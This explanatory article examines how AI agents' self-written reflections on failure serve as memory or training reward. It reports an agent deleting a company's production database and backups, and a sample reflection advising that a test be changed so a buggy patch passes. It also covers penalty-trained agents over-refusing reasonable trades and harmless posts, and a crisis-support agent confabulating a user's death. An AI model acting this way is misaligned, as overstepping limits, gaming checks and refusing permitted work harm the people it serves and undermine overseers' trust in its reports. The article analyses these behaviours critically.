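# Self-generated reflections on failure as reward or memory for AI agents

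## What an agent's reflection on failure is, and what can ground it

In AI research, a reflection is text that an agent writes about its own past attempt at a task, covering what happened, why, how bad it was and what to do next. Developers mostly either store reflections on failure for the agent to read in later attempts, or derive a score from them and train the agent to raise that score. Many reflections read like a technician's notes, but others use the language of regret, and one system writes narratives of its own suffering. Because the agent that failed also writes the account, anyone relying on it has to ask what, apart from the agent's own writing, connects it to the facts.

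### Agents, trajectories and the writing of a reflection

A large language model generates text using numerical parameters, called weights, that are set by training. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) defines language-model agents as systems that use such a model as a reasoning engine to interact with an environment, make decisions and carry out actions over time. The environment may be a website, a simulated household or a folder of program code. Because an agent can edit files, use login keys and call outside services by itself, its mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, can have effects without a person acting on them.

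An attempt proceeds in steps. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and the environment changes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the whole course of an attempt as a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, s_T),

where s is the state of the environment, o an observation and a an action. The agent usually sees only part of each state. What it can read back afterwards is the list of its own actions and of what the environment returned, and "trajectory" has that narrower meaning from here on. The rule that leads from this history to the next action is the agent's policy, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies with the model's internal parameters. Developers can therefore change an agent's behaviour by altering the weights, or leave the weights alone and alter the text that the model reads.

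When an attempt ends, the surrounding program gives the model its trajectory and any sign of how the attempt went, then asks for an account. That account is the reflection. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Reflexion*. The wording of the request affects what the model writes. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, ask for a consequential assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. A model asked for a lesson tends to supply one whether or not the attempt contained any. The prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model to answer IGNORE "rather than inventing experience".

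### Four claims in one text

Suppose an online shop has a function that averages a product's star ratings, and the function crashes on products that nobody has reviewed. An agent gets the job of fixing it. It opens the code of the product page, which prints "No reviews yet" when the average is `None`, the programming language's marker for a missing value. It then changes the function so that an empty list of reviews gives 0, runs it once on an empty list, gets 0 without a crash, and submits the patch. The project's automatic tests reject it. Here are three reflections that the agent might write:

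- A: "The function returns 0 for a product without reviews, but the page needs `None`. Customers would have seen new products rated at zero stars. Return `None`."
- B: "The patch still crashes, because I edited the wrong file. This is a disaster for the shop. Next time, check what the product page expects before choosing a return value."
- C: "The function returns 0 where the page needs `None`. The difference is cosmetic. Next time, change the test so that it accepts 0."

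Reflection A is right throughout. Reflection B is wrong about the event, since the function no longer crashes, and wrong about the cause, since the agent edited the right file. It also exaggerates the harm, because the tests stopped the patch before any customer saw it. But its advice is good, because an agent that followed it would look at the product page, find `None` and repair the bug. Reflection C gets the event and the cause right but understates what customers would have seen, and its advice would leave the bug in place and disable the check that caught it. C is therefore the more accurate account of what happened, even though B would be more useful for writing the next patch.

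Success on the next attempt does not prove that the reflection was right. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that an attempt may succeed even when the reflection was uninformative, and that a useful reflection may lead to progress without completing the task.

All four claims appear in a coding agent's statement about its own failure. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprinted the answer the agent gave when the company confronted it. The agent described the deletion, blamed it on guessing instead of verifying, called it "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", and wrote that it should have asked first or found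 a non-destructive solution.

These claims need different evidence. A log of the call to the hosting company can confirm the deletion. Whether it was irreversible depends on what the hosting company could restore. The cause is even harder to establish. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had acted on its own to fix a credential mismatch, but Business Today itself reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". The confession's fluency and severity don't help to choose between these explanations.

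### Why the cause is hard to name

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns. Training that uses only the final result penalises an early mistake and the many sound actions that followed it equally. A written reflection could help because it can single out one step, unlike a bare "failed", but showing that the step caused the failure is harder than naming it.

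Zhang makes the notion of credit precise with a comparison. Take the state just before the action, let the agent carry out the actual action a from there, and then restore the same state and try a substitute a′. With R for the final result, the credit due to the action is the average of

R(a) − R(a′).

Whether the agent's edit helped or hurt depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the shop's project has 20 tests. The original code passes 15, the agent's patch, which returns 0, passes 17, and a patch that returns `None` passes all 20. The agent's patch passes two more tests than the original code but three fewer than the patch that returns `None`. An agent that calls its edit "the mistake" in a reflection is comparing it with the `None` patch without saying so.

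Sometimes an agent cannot even tell from the record whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small construction. An agent takes action 1 on half of its attempts and action 0 on the other half, and it always succeeds. An unrecorded condition determines which action it takes. In one possible world, action 1 would always work, and action 0 works only under the condition in which the agent takes it. In another, the roles are reversed. Action 1 is the better choice in the first world and the worse choice in the second, but both worlds produce the same records, so rereading them cannot show which world the agent is in. Restoring the state and trying the other action can, provided that the rest of the procedure stays the same. Restoring the state is easy for a folder of code but may be impossible after a database has been deleted or a customer has read a message.

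### Use as memory and use as reward

A memory signal is stored text that the agent reads and acts on in later attempts, while the model's weights stay unchanged. In Hu and colleagues' scheme, an agent's memory system selects what to keep from an attempt, may merge or discard entries, and retrieves some of them when the agent next acts. A reward signal is a score that the model is trained to increase. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of one such score.

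One reflection can serve as both memory and reward. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews its trajectory and produces a lesson, a guess at whether the attempt succeeded, and a score φ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed. The lesson goes into memory. The score becomes an extra reward, equal to φ minus a baseline Φ, or zero if that difference is negative. The baseline is the highest average success rate among earlier groups of attempts at the same task. With a baseline of 0.25, a failed attempt that the model scores at 0.60 earns an extra 0.35. If an accurate score would have been 0.30, the bonus should have been 0.05, and the model's overestimate made it seven times as large.

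An error in memory does harm when later attempts read it. If the agent stores reflection C, any attempt that retrieves it may tamper with a test. Reflection B does less harm on this bug, although its remark about the wrong file could lead a later attempt to search in the wrong place. Bad entries can persist and mislead the agent on many tasks. But an entry is still a sentence, so a person can find and delete it, and a new observation can contradict it before the agent acts.

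Training on a reward uses only the number, so the quality of the advice makes no difference. If the developer converts the severity claim into the score, the word "cosmetic" would lead training to treat the failed patch as nearly acceptable, and the word "disaster" would make every step of the attempt less likely, including the sensible one of opening the product page. After the update, the error can't be removed by deleting a sentence, and RetroAgent describes experience held only in a model's parameters as difficult to retrieve and inspect. The model also learns to produce more of the attempts that receive undeserved high scores, so repeated training reinforces an error that favours some attempts over others. If the same training shapes the model's scoring, the scores can drift as well. An error that is equal for all attempts may do little harm where a method only compares attempts with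 one another.

Outside checks can cover one part of a reflection and miss the rest. One variant of RetroAgent rewards the model when its guess at success or failure matches the real outcome. This may improve the reflection as a whole, but it does not directly check the score or the lesson. Light and colleagues study a third use of reflections, which is to train the model to reproduce a reflection's text. The model then learns to write whatever the text contains, right or wrong.

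### Degrees of grounding

A signal is externally grounded to the extent that it depends on something the agent did not write, such as a test result, an observation or a person's report. Each degree of grounding supports some of a reflection's claims better than others.

A verdict is an outside judgement that an attempt succeeded or failed. In the shop example, the verdict is the word "rejected". It contradicts any reflection that claims success, but it is compatible with A, B and C, so an agent that receives only the verdict must get its diagnosis from elsewhere.

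Detailed feedback contains more information. A failing test might print "expected `None`, got 0". This output shows that B was wrong to say the patch still crashes, and it nearly specifies the fix. It does not show how much the error would have mattered to customers or which of the agent's earlier steps led it to choose 0.

Without the tests, the agent submits its patch and gets no verdict, but its reflection can still be grounded in the trajectory. The trajectory contains the code of the product page and the 0 that the function returned, and from these two observations alone the agent can work out that unreviewed products will appear with zero stars. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on the idea that when an agent clicks the wrong button or fills in a form incorrectly, the resulting error messages and page changes are informative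 even if the website never issues a reward. The paper also notes that this feedback can be incomplete, since a form may appear to go through without any indication of whether each field was correct.

A trajectory contains the agent's own statements as well as observations. If the agent wrote "all tests pass" without running any, that statement cannot ground a reflection. A model may also fail to use the evidence it has. For example, it can have the product page's code in its context and still produce reflection B, a diagnosis that does not depend on that code.

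An unverified report from someone else is weaker. Suppose a shop employee writes, "Your change broke the ratings." The report comes from outside the agent, but its value depends on how the employee knows. She may have looked at the page, or she may be passing on a complaint about something else. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes a similar condition in a proposal by Sutton and the AI researcher David Silver. They want agents to learn from measurable signals such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results, and they accept human feedback when it is based on the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes. Someone who has only read the recipe can predict the taste but can't report it.

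A reflection has the weakest grounding when the agent has only the task description and its own patch, with no test, output or product page to check. The reflection may still be true, because the model has general knowledge about programs and can reason well from it. But it contains no information about the outcome, so the agent could have written the same words whether the patch passed or failed.

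### Two meanings of regret

Counterfactual regret is the payoff of the best available alternative minus the payoff received. In the shop example, with one point for each test passed, the agent's patch earned 17 and returning `None` would have earned 20, so the regret is 3. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) uses the word in a related sense, as a measure of performance over a series of decisions. In that setting, researchers commonly compare the agent's total payoff over many rounds with what the best single option would have earned if chosen every round. They call the regret sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

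The subtraction requires the payoff of an option the agent did not choose. In some settings the environment reveals the payoff of every option after each choice, so the agent can calculate its regret directly. In the shop example, somebody can restore the code, try the other patch and count the passing tests. Elsewhere the agent has to estimate the payoff. If it believes that returning `None` would have passed only 18 tests, it will estimate its regret as 1 instead of 3, and if it never thinks of `None`, it may estimate zero.

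Expressed regret is words of regret in a model's output, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to them. In *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a language model's regret as its explicit expression of regret when it is shown evidence contradicting misinformation it gave earlier. Their definition does not require a payoff for an alternative action.

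Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, describe human regret as a negative emotion with three components: a representation of the actual outcome, a sense of personal responsibility for it, and a representation of a better outcome that the person imagines another action would have brought. They warn that people who know little about their options are likely to imagine this better outcome wrongly. For example, a customer who dislikes a new coffee may regret not ordering another drink that would have tasted no better.

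Expressed regret can therefore overstate or understate counterfactual regret. If no possible patch could have passed more than 17 of the shop's tests, the counterfactual regret would be zero, however sorry the agent sounded. With the actual numbers, the counterfactual regret is 3 whether the reflection describes a disaster or a cosmetic difference, because both reflections are about the same submission.

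## An agent that writes narratives of its own suffering

Reflection B in the shop example was a technical note with one emotional exaggeration, which was to call a rejected patch a disaster. *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety* (Mopgar, 2026) proposes making such language the core of an agent's memory. After causing an irreversible loss, the agent writes a first-person account of what the loss means to it and carries that account into every later decision. Mopgar, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, reports that these agents learn to avoid the kind of risk that led to their loss, while agents with numerical penalties start to refuse reasonable risks as well. The experiments support a difference between the two kinds of agent, but it is much less clear that suffering explains it, because agents that read about the same losses in plain text did just as well.

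### The case for suffering over numbers

Mopgar's argument begins with patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. They could still reason, but they made ruinous decisions in their own lives. Mopgar concludes that emotion provides information about consequences that reasoning alone does not. The neuroscience is less settled. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which bodily responses often accompany or follow a person's knowledge of the better option, so they may not cause the good choice.

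Mopgar objects to reinforcement learning, which trains agents on rewards and penalties, because a penalty records only the size of a loss and the agent "resets between episodes". The objection about resetting is only half right. The environment resets, but the agent keeps the changes to its weights, which are what it has learned. The objection about size is stronger. A penalty of −10,000 omits most of what is in Mopgar's alternative, "I moved too fast, I ignored the signals, I lost everything". But that sentence both expresses distress and names a cause, and a dry incident report could name the same cause.

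Mopgar writes the proposed replacement for a penalty as

S(a, o, H, I) = f(loss, meaning(o | H), void(o | I), irreversibility),

where a is the action, o the outcome, H the agent's history of consequences and I its current identity. The same outcome can therefore produce a different "suffering state" in an agent with a different past. Mopgar gives no rule for computing f. In practice a language model writes a paragraph, and nothing comes out that training could minimise, as it would a cost function in the usual sense. The model's weights never change, so the suffering narrative is a memory signal.

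Mopgar calls the result functional suffering, meaning states that influence behaviour the way suffering influences human behaviour. The paper does not claim that the agent experiences anything, and leaves that question to philosophy. It also says that its central claim is not that AI systems should suffer.

### From a loss to a story

The system has four components. All of them use the same language model, and they differ in what the prompt asks for and when.

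- The Consequence Processor runs after an irreversible event. It asks the model for a bare statement of the facts, then for what the loss means in the light of the agent's story so far, and finally for a first-person, present-tense account of the experience. Mopgar specifies that this last text is neither a lesson nor a policy.
- The Character State is the story itself, a passage of text that the system inserts into every later prompt. It contains past losses, the agent's attitude to risk, and particular people and unanswered questions. The agent does not search it for relevant entries, as many memory systems would, but reads all of it each time.
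- The Anticipatory Scan comes before each response. It asks what the agent's attention has landed on, and whether this connects to an earlier loss or belongs to the present person. It also asks for the worst outcome the agent imagines and a dread level (low, medium, high or extreme). Only then does the model write its reply.
- The Story Update follows each turn of a conversation. It asks for the single detail that stays from the moment, and for a new version of the story that includes it.

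The system's main information from outside is the experimenter's initial description of the loss and what people say to the agent in conversation. The model itself writes everything the system builds on these. None of the fields records the evidence for a statement or how sure the agent is of it. If the model misjudges what a loss means, the error becomes part of the story, and the next rewrite builds on it.

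The story can also lose facts, although Mopgar describes it as cumulative, with earlier losses always present. In one experiment, an agent in a crisis-support role dealt with four people in turn. One vanished mid-conversation, one gave up on it and left, one came back having hurt herself, and one died. The agent's story grew from 71 words to 123 after the first loss and stood at 105 after the death. After one more conversation, with a user called Jamie, it was down to 38 words. Mopgar prints all 38. They are mostly about the word "little", which Jamie had used, and they mention none of the four people and no death. Mopgar describes this as distillation, a way of carrying more in fewer words, but an agent prompted with only those words could not learn from them that anyone had died.

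### Ten runs of a trading decision

The best-supported results concern trading. In one experiment, three agents began with $100,000. The first lost nothing, the second lost $8,000 and then $30,000, and the third lost $45,000 in a single trade. In another experiment, three agents had identical losses, but one received them as numerical penalties, one as plain-text descriptions, and one through the full suffering architecture. Each agent then considered a high-risk trade and a moderate one, and could enter fully, take a reduced position or refuse. Mopgar ran every combination ten times.

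| What the agent carried | High-risk trade | Moderate trade |
|---|---|---|
| *Different histories* | | |
| No losses | 9 reduced, 1 refused | 9 reduced, 1 entered |
| Narrative of two losses | 10 refused | 8 reduced, 1 entered, 1 unclear |
| Narrative of one large loss | 10 refused | 9 reduced, 1 entered |
| *Same history, different formats* | | |
| Numerical penalties | 10 refused | 9 refused, 1 reduced |
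| Plain text | 10 refused | 10 reduced |
| Suffering narrative | 10 refused | 9 reduced, 1 refused |

Mopgar counts any position in the moderate trade, full or reduced, as correct. The agents with suffering narratives were correct in nine of ten runs, and those with numerical penalties in one of ten. With so few runs, the exact 95% intervals are wide, from about 55% to nearly 100% for narratives and from below 1% to about 45% for penalties. The intervals still do not overlap, and if the two formats had the same effect, a gap this large would occur only about once in a thousand tries. The difference is therefore probably real for this trade and this model. How far it extends to other trades is unknown, because every run repeated the same scenario.

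The narrative and plain-text agents, by contrast, differed by one run, in favour of plain text. An earlier single run had suggested that the narrative agent did better. It entered the moderate trade fully, with a stated confidence of 7 out of 10, while the plain-text agent took a reduced position and, according to Mopgar, could not say where the limit of acceptable risk was. When Mopgar repeated the comparison ten times, the narrative agent never entered fully.

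### Information or emotion

In that first run, the narrative agent wrote that it entered the trade because the opportunity did not depend on a drug approval or an earnings report, showed no insider selling and was not in biotech. These reasons all drew on what it knew about the kind of trade that had failed before. The numerical agent had only the sizes of its losses, not the kind of trade that had caused them, so it could not tell whether an energy stock resembled the earlier failures. Its refusal was defensible, since it knew only that recent trades had gone very badly.

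The suffering narrative therefore differs from the penalty in both information and emotion, so the experiment doesn't show that the emotion caused the result. Adding a short label to the penalty, such as "biotech, insider selling", would have helped to separate the two. The closest comparison is the plain-text agent, which had the facts without the suffering and took a position all ten times. Mopgar argues in the discussion that the suffering mechanism "appears necessary" because rules and numbers lack its sensitivity to context, but the plain-text agent had that sensitivity without the mechanism.

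On the moderate trade, the agent with no losses and the agent that had lost $45,000 each took a reduced position nine times and a full position once. Mopgar takes the second agent's willingness to trade as a sign of wisdom, since it could tell this trade from the one that had caused its loss. But this language model may recommend a reduced position for such a trade with or without the story, in which case the story had no effect on the decision.

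History did matter on the high-risk trade. The agent without losses usually took a reduced position, while agents with losses always refused. But agents whose losses were recorded as numbers or plain text refused just as reliably, so any record of heavy losses seems to be enough. The scarred agents also had less money left, $62,000 and $55,000 compared with the unscarred agent's $100,000. Their smaller balances may also have made them cautious, regardless of how they remembered the losses.

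All of this assumes that entering the moderate trade was right and entering the risky one was wrong, which Mopgar decided when writing the scenarios. No simulated market determined what each trade would have earned, so nobody can calculate how much an agent gave up by refusing one. The gambling game that Ho and colleagues used does have payoffs. Agents drew repeatedly from four decks of cards, two of which paid $100 per draw but lost money in the long run, while the other two paid $50 and made money. An agent that avoids the good decks out of excessive caution ends up with less money, and that loss can be measured without relying on the experimenter's judgment of its reasons.

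Mopgar also compared the three formats in content moderation, with five runs per condition. Each agent had a record of two mistakes. It had removed a sound piece of health journalism as misinformation, and it had left up a post that led a user to stop taking prescribed medication and suffer permanent kidney damage. The harmless test case was a chicken soup recipe with a folksy health claim. The agents with numerical penalties flagged it in three of five runs. The plain-text and narrative agents allowed it every time, repeating the tie between those two formats. Even if penalties and narratives had the same effect, a split as lopsided as three flags to none would occur about one time in six, so this adds little to the trading result.

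The other test case was a dubious article about statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. Readers were commenting that they had stopped taking their medication. The numeric and plain-text agents escalated the article in all five runs. The narrative agent escalated it three times, gave no clear decision once and removed it once. The first of its two losses had come from wrongly removing a health article. One run proves nothing, but one would not expect another removal from an agent that had learned specifically from that loss.

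Other studies have varied emotion while keeping the facts of the task the same. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put short first-person emotional sentences before benchmark questions, with instructions that they must not alter the questions' numbers or facts. Accuracy usually changed very little, and stronger wording added only a modest further change. The effects varied more in questions about social situations. Ho and colleagues had agents imagine an emotional scene before playing the gambling game, and found no significant effect on their decisions on average. In some settings, though, anger made agents less responsive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks. The emotion in both studies was unrelated to the task, whereas in Mopgar's system it concerns losses like the one the agent is trying to avoid.

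In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tested how emotion about relevant events affects a model's choice, though in a very small model and without a written narrative. Glover recorded the model's internal activity while it processed an experience, and later added the emotional part of that activity back in while the model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had come to harm, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. In 40 responses per condition, the model chose the safe path 20% of the time with no memory, 22% with the emotional signal alone, 52% with a factual description alone and 80% with both.

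In Glover's experiment, emotion added something to the facts, which supports Mopgar's idea better than Mopgar's own comparison with plain text does. But the emotional signal was useless without the facts. At the strength needed to affect choices, it also made about half of the responses digress into unrelated stories.

### Counting the phrases that the prompt asks for

To answer the possible objection that an ordinary language model would do equally well with the same information, Mopgar reports an ablation, which removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. One agent processed the four crisis-support losses through the full architecture. The "vanilla" agent used the same model but read a plain narrative of the losses instead. Both then talked to three scripted characters. Priya is a teacher having a hard year, with a supportive partner. Jamie discloses suicidal thoughts but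 is stable. Leena is a nurse, alone at 3am, whose lines recall three of the earlier losses.

The main result is that the architecture produced ten "personal grounding phrases" in the conversation with Leena, while the vanilla agent produced none. Mopgar's example of such a phrase is "I hold Leena as her own person and this moment as hers". Before every reply, the Anticipatory Scan prompts the model to consider whether what it notices connects to prior losses or is "held as this person's own situation", and the example repeats nearly the same wording. Mopgar instead asked the vanilla agent what stood out, what could go wrong and how serious the situation was, so it had little occasion to write such phrases. The difference clearly shows that the model follows its prompt, but not that the agent with more phrases understands Leena better.

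When it came to noticing resemblances, the two were equal. Each produced 11 references that Mopgar counted as echoes of earlier losses.

Mopgar also compares how well each agent distinguished Jamie's crisis from Priya's ordinary difficulties. With low dread scored as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, the architecture averaged 1.20 for Jamie and 0.75 for Priya, a gap of 0.45. The vanilla agent averaged 1.40 and 1.00, a gap of 0.40. Jamie's average comes from only five ratings, so moving one of them by a single step changes the gap by 0.20, four times the architecture's advantage. In an earlier experiment with the same two characters and the same four losses, the architecture's gap was 0.65, so the gap varied more between two runs of the architecture than between the architecture and the vanilla agent.

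The largest difference in dread was over Leena, where the architecture averaged 1.20 and the vanilla agent 1.60. Mopgar interprets the higher figure as overreaction. That may be right, but Leena is a scripted character whose story ends with the script, so the experiment can't show how worried a helper should have been. The person who had died in the earlier sequence was also a care worker. For a crisis service, underestimating the risk to a caller like Leena could be a worse mistake than overreacting.

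The ablation removes three of the four prompts and the persistent story together, so this single comparison cannot show what each component contributes. Mopgar still credits each one with a separate benefit. It claims, for example, that the Story Update keeps the agent from slipping back into habits from its training.

### What the experiments do support

A more modest version of Mopgar's proposal survives these objections, and it does not require the agent's account to sound like suffering. A model that learns in words what went wrong can become wary of similar cases without refusing dissimilar ones, whereas a model that learns only how much it lost may refuse too much. Over these short sequences, writing the lesson as a story of suffering did not make the agent refuse everything, even though the prompt was full of dread. The question in the Anticipatory Scan, which asks whether the agent's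 alarm comes from the present case or an old one, might also make its ratings steadier, and the lower scores for Leena are compatible with that.

Mopgar acknowledges several limits. The experiments on how a story carries over to new users, passes between agents, builds up over several losses and changes after good news were each run only once. The series of losses stopped at four, and a longer one might produce paralysis, or a story so full that new events no longer change it. A weaker language model may also write poorer accounts, which makes the results harder to check because Mopgar does not name the model or print the full prompts. As of early October 2026, no reply to the paper or attempt to repeat its experiments appears to have been published.

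### When the story goes beyond the record

The trading agents received an accurate description of their losses, but in the crisis-support experiments the agent had to work out some of the facts itself. In the first experiment, an agent with no history talked at 3am with a character called Elena, a palliative care worker who disclosed suicidal thoughts. She ended the conversation by saying that she didn't know whether it had helped. The next morning the agent read a news article about a palliative care worker who had died by suicide. Nobody told the agent that this was Elena, but it inferred this from matching details. Its new story began, "Elena has died. I am still standing in it".

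The article is external evidence that a palliative care worker died, but the agent inferred that the worker was Elena from her occupation, the timing and whatever other details matched. The guess may be reasonable, and a careful human helper might have the same fear, but would also try to find out whether it was true, or at least remember that it was a guess. The agent's story includes the conclusion without the reasoning or the doubt, and Mopgar presents this as a success because the agent carried the death "as irreversible weight, not as data". The agent would have written the same words if Elena were alive, and the story would then be a confabulation.

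A smaller example came from the conversation itself, when one of the agent's replies to Elena broke off mid-word, after the letter "h". Language model output often stops like this for technical reasons, such as a length limit, so the cutoff may have been a software accident. In its story, the agent treated the fragment as an unfinished sentence between it and Elena. After the news article, it made the fragment part of its bereavement, describing itself as "holding the h that will never be answered".

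The belief about Elena then affected the agent's next session, with a man called Mark. The agent repeatedly linked his silences to Elena, and Mopgar acknowledges that it was consistently too careful with him. Mark asked whether it was even listening, and left unsure that the conversation had helped. Glover warns that emotional memory in general risks preserving "whatever was felt, not whatever was true". A factual note can mislead in the same way, but one that reads "news report, possibly Elena, unconfirmed" lets the next reader discount it.

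The first agent also passed the story to an agent that had met neither Elena nor Mark, which Mopgar calls Agent F. Over six turns, the first agent described what it carried, and Agent F adopted its images of Elena's closed door and the clock on Mark's dashboard. Agent F described what it had received as weight rather than information. It then talked to Sam, a nurse who had lost a patient and was sitting in a hospital car park, unable to drive home. A control agent with no inherited story also talked to Sam. Agent F referred to the inherited images on every turn and sounded stiller and more permissive, while the control agent focused on Sam's own words and was slightly more directive. Sam was able to drive by the end of both conversations.

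Mopgar lists the identical outcome as a limitation and claims only that the story changed the quality of the agent's presence. But both agents faced the same script, with Sam's last line fixed in advance, so Sam would have driven home whatever they wrote. The experiment shows that a story written by one agent can change another agent's manner, but it could not have detected any effect on the person being helped.

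One advantage of fixed scripts is that they show what the agent's dread responds to. Priya spoke the same four turns before the losses and after each of them, yet average dread was 0.25 before the first loss and 0.75 after every loss. Mopgar attributes the rise to the turn in which Priya mentions her supportive partner, whose rating it says went from low to medium because the agent had learned to doubt whether support is enough. This explanation is specific and psychologically plausible, but in Mopgar's own table that turn was already rated medium before any loss and stayed there. The ratings that rose were for her opening line and the turn after it, and the printed averages agree with the table.

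Three users later returned to thank the agent or say that it had helped them. Average dread for Priya then fell to 0.50, while a comparison agent that had three neutral conversations stayed at 0.75. Mopgar regards this as integration, meaning that past losses have become part of the agent's ability to help. The whole difference comes from one rating in one run, which moved from medium to low. That rating also accounts for the reported finding that the agent with grateful users became better at telling Jamie's crisis from Priya's troubles. Both agents averaged 1.50 for Jamie, so the gap between the two characters was wider for that agent only because its dread for Priya was lower.

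Thanks from users are a kind of external evidence that an agent's conversations help people, and may give it some reason to worry less. But the thanks concern other people and don't change Priya's situation. Users who return to say thank you are also a favourable sample, because those who died cannot report back.

Mopgar's standard for judging the narratives does not guard against such errors. For the conversations with Elena and Mark, the paper counts a narrative as "living with" a consequence if it uses the present tense and specific detail and reaches no resolution. The past tense and phrases such as "I have learned" mark it as merely "processing" the consequence, which counts as failure. By this standard, reflection A in the shop example would fail because it ends with an instruction to return `None`. So would the trading agent's remark that the new opportunity was not in biotech and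 showed no insider selling, which applies a lesson to a new case and is the best reasoning quoted in the paper. If the crisis-support agent later discovered that Elena was alive, it would have to draw a conclusion and update to correct the story, and Mopgar's criterion fails an agent that "concludes, updates, and moves on".

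## Why a source cannot establish its own reliability

If the crisis-support agent had reread its story to check whether Elena was dead, it would have found its own earlier statement that she was. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long debated such checks, mostly using the human senses and everyday instruments as examples. Their arguments explain why an agent cannot show that its reflections are reliable by consulting those same reflections, though the reflections may still be correct.

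### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
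3. So on this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank.
4. On many other days, with various readings, the same reasoning gives a match each time.
5. So the reading always matches the contents, and the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every step meets this standard. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing step 1. The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing step 2, and the rest follows by ordinary deduction and generalisation. She ends up with a justified belief that her gauge works without ever checking the fuel level any other way. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be mistaken.

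Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even without the generalisation in step 5. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge either always matches the tank or never does, she can reach the conclusion from a single reading, and the argument is no better than before.

The mistake is in how step 3 uses step 2. Roxanne can reasonably trust the gauge when she drives, but to observe that it matches the fuel level, she would need to learn that level some other way. Instead she uses one reading twice, first as what the gauge shows and then as a fact about the tank. She would have counted a match even if the needle had been stuck at "full" and the tank had been empty.

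This diagnosis conflicts with closure, the principle that justification for a set of premises extends to whatever they entail. Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, so anyone who says Roxanne is justified in believing the first two but not the third has to give up closure. Many philosophers are unwilling to do that, and some instead deny that an unchecked gauge justifies step 2.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone who is unsure of a train's departure time recalls a page of the timetable to check it. Wittgenstein replies that the remembered page cannot confirm the time unless the memory of the page can itself be tested. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents are true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". The extra copies could reveal a smudge or a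 missing page in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, which would be printed in all of them.

### Tests with only one possible result

Titelbaum's own objection to bootstrapping starts from an old idea, that an investigation which cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" when three conditions hold:

- Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
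- She knows beforehand that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it.
- She knows beforehand that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

If bootstrapping works and Roxanne knows it, she meets all three conditions. Before she looks at the dial, she knows that every reading will count as evidence that the gauge is reliable.

Titelbaum illustrates the absurdity with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. Even if the rumour is right and every story is true, the stories give the king no more reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard similar ones if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the idea to the eighteenth-century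 philosopher Thomas Reid, who ridiculed trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

Vogel had doubted this diagnosis. He pointed out that a person's way of knowing that she is conscious can never return the answer "no", yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum answers that the first condition fails in that case, since anyone able to ask the question already has justification for the answer. Roxanne starts without any justification for trusting her gauge, and a developer starts without any for trusting a new agent's reflections, so the gauge is the better comparison.

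No-lose investigations would be impossible if people could always notice when they lacked justification. If Roxanne finished her readings and noticed that she had no justification for trusting the gauge, she could infer that it is unreliable, because she knows a reliable gauge would have given her some. The second condition would then fail. If she were instead certain to end up with justification, she could foresee this and would have it from the start, so the first condition would fail. Titelbaum proves the result using closure and a principle about foreseeable justification. Reliabilists generally deny that people can always notice when they lack justification, and the crisis-support agent's certainty about Elena's death gives no reason to assume that a language model can.

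### Whether some circularity is harmless

Stewart Cohen argues that the problem arises for any theory, not only reliabilism, on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has justification for thinking the source reliable. He named it the problem of easy knowledge in 2002. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses an example in which Cohen's son worries that a red-looking table in a shop may be a white table under red lights. Cohen imagines answering that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. This answer should not satisfy the boy, because his father has not checked the lighting.

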